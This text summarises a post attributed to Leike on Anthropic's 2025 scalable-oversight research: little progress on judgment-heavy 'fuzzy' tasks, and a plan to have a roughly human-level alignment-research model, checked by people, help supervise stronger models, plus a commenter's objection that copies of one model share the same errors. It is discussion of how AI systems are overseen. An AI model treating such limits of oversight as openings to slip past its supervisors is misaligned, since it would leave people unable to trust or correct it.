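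For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on scalable oversight focused on "hard fuzzy tasks", which require judgment and have no clear measure of success. Leike reports little progress. The best guess was that the tasks the researchers had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so their methods added little. Assisted oversight may still work on fuzzy tasks, but Leike's 2022 case for optimism depended on evaluating research, much of which is fuzzy.

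Leike was nevertheless more optimistic than before, because people may not have to supervise a superhuman system directly. They could build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they still understand it, and let it work on supervising stronger models. If its judgment was poor, researchers could have it try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

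A commenter on the post objected that human scientists correct one another because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same ones. Having the same model replicate a result would catch chance findings but could repeat an error of judgment. The commenter also doubted that people could check the fuzzy parts separately, because even writing research code involves many small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to report.
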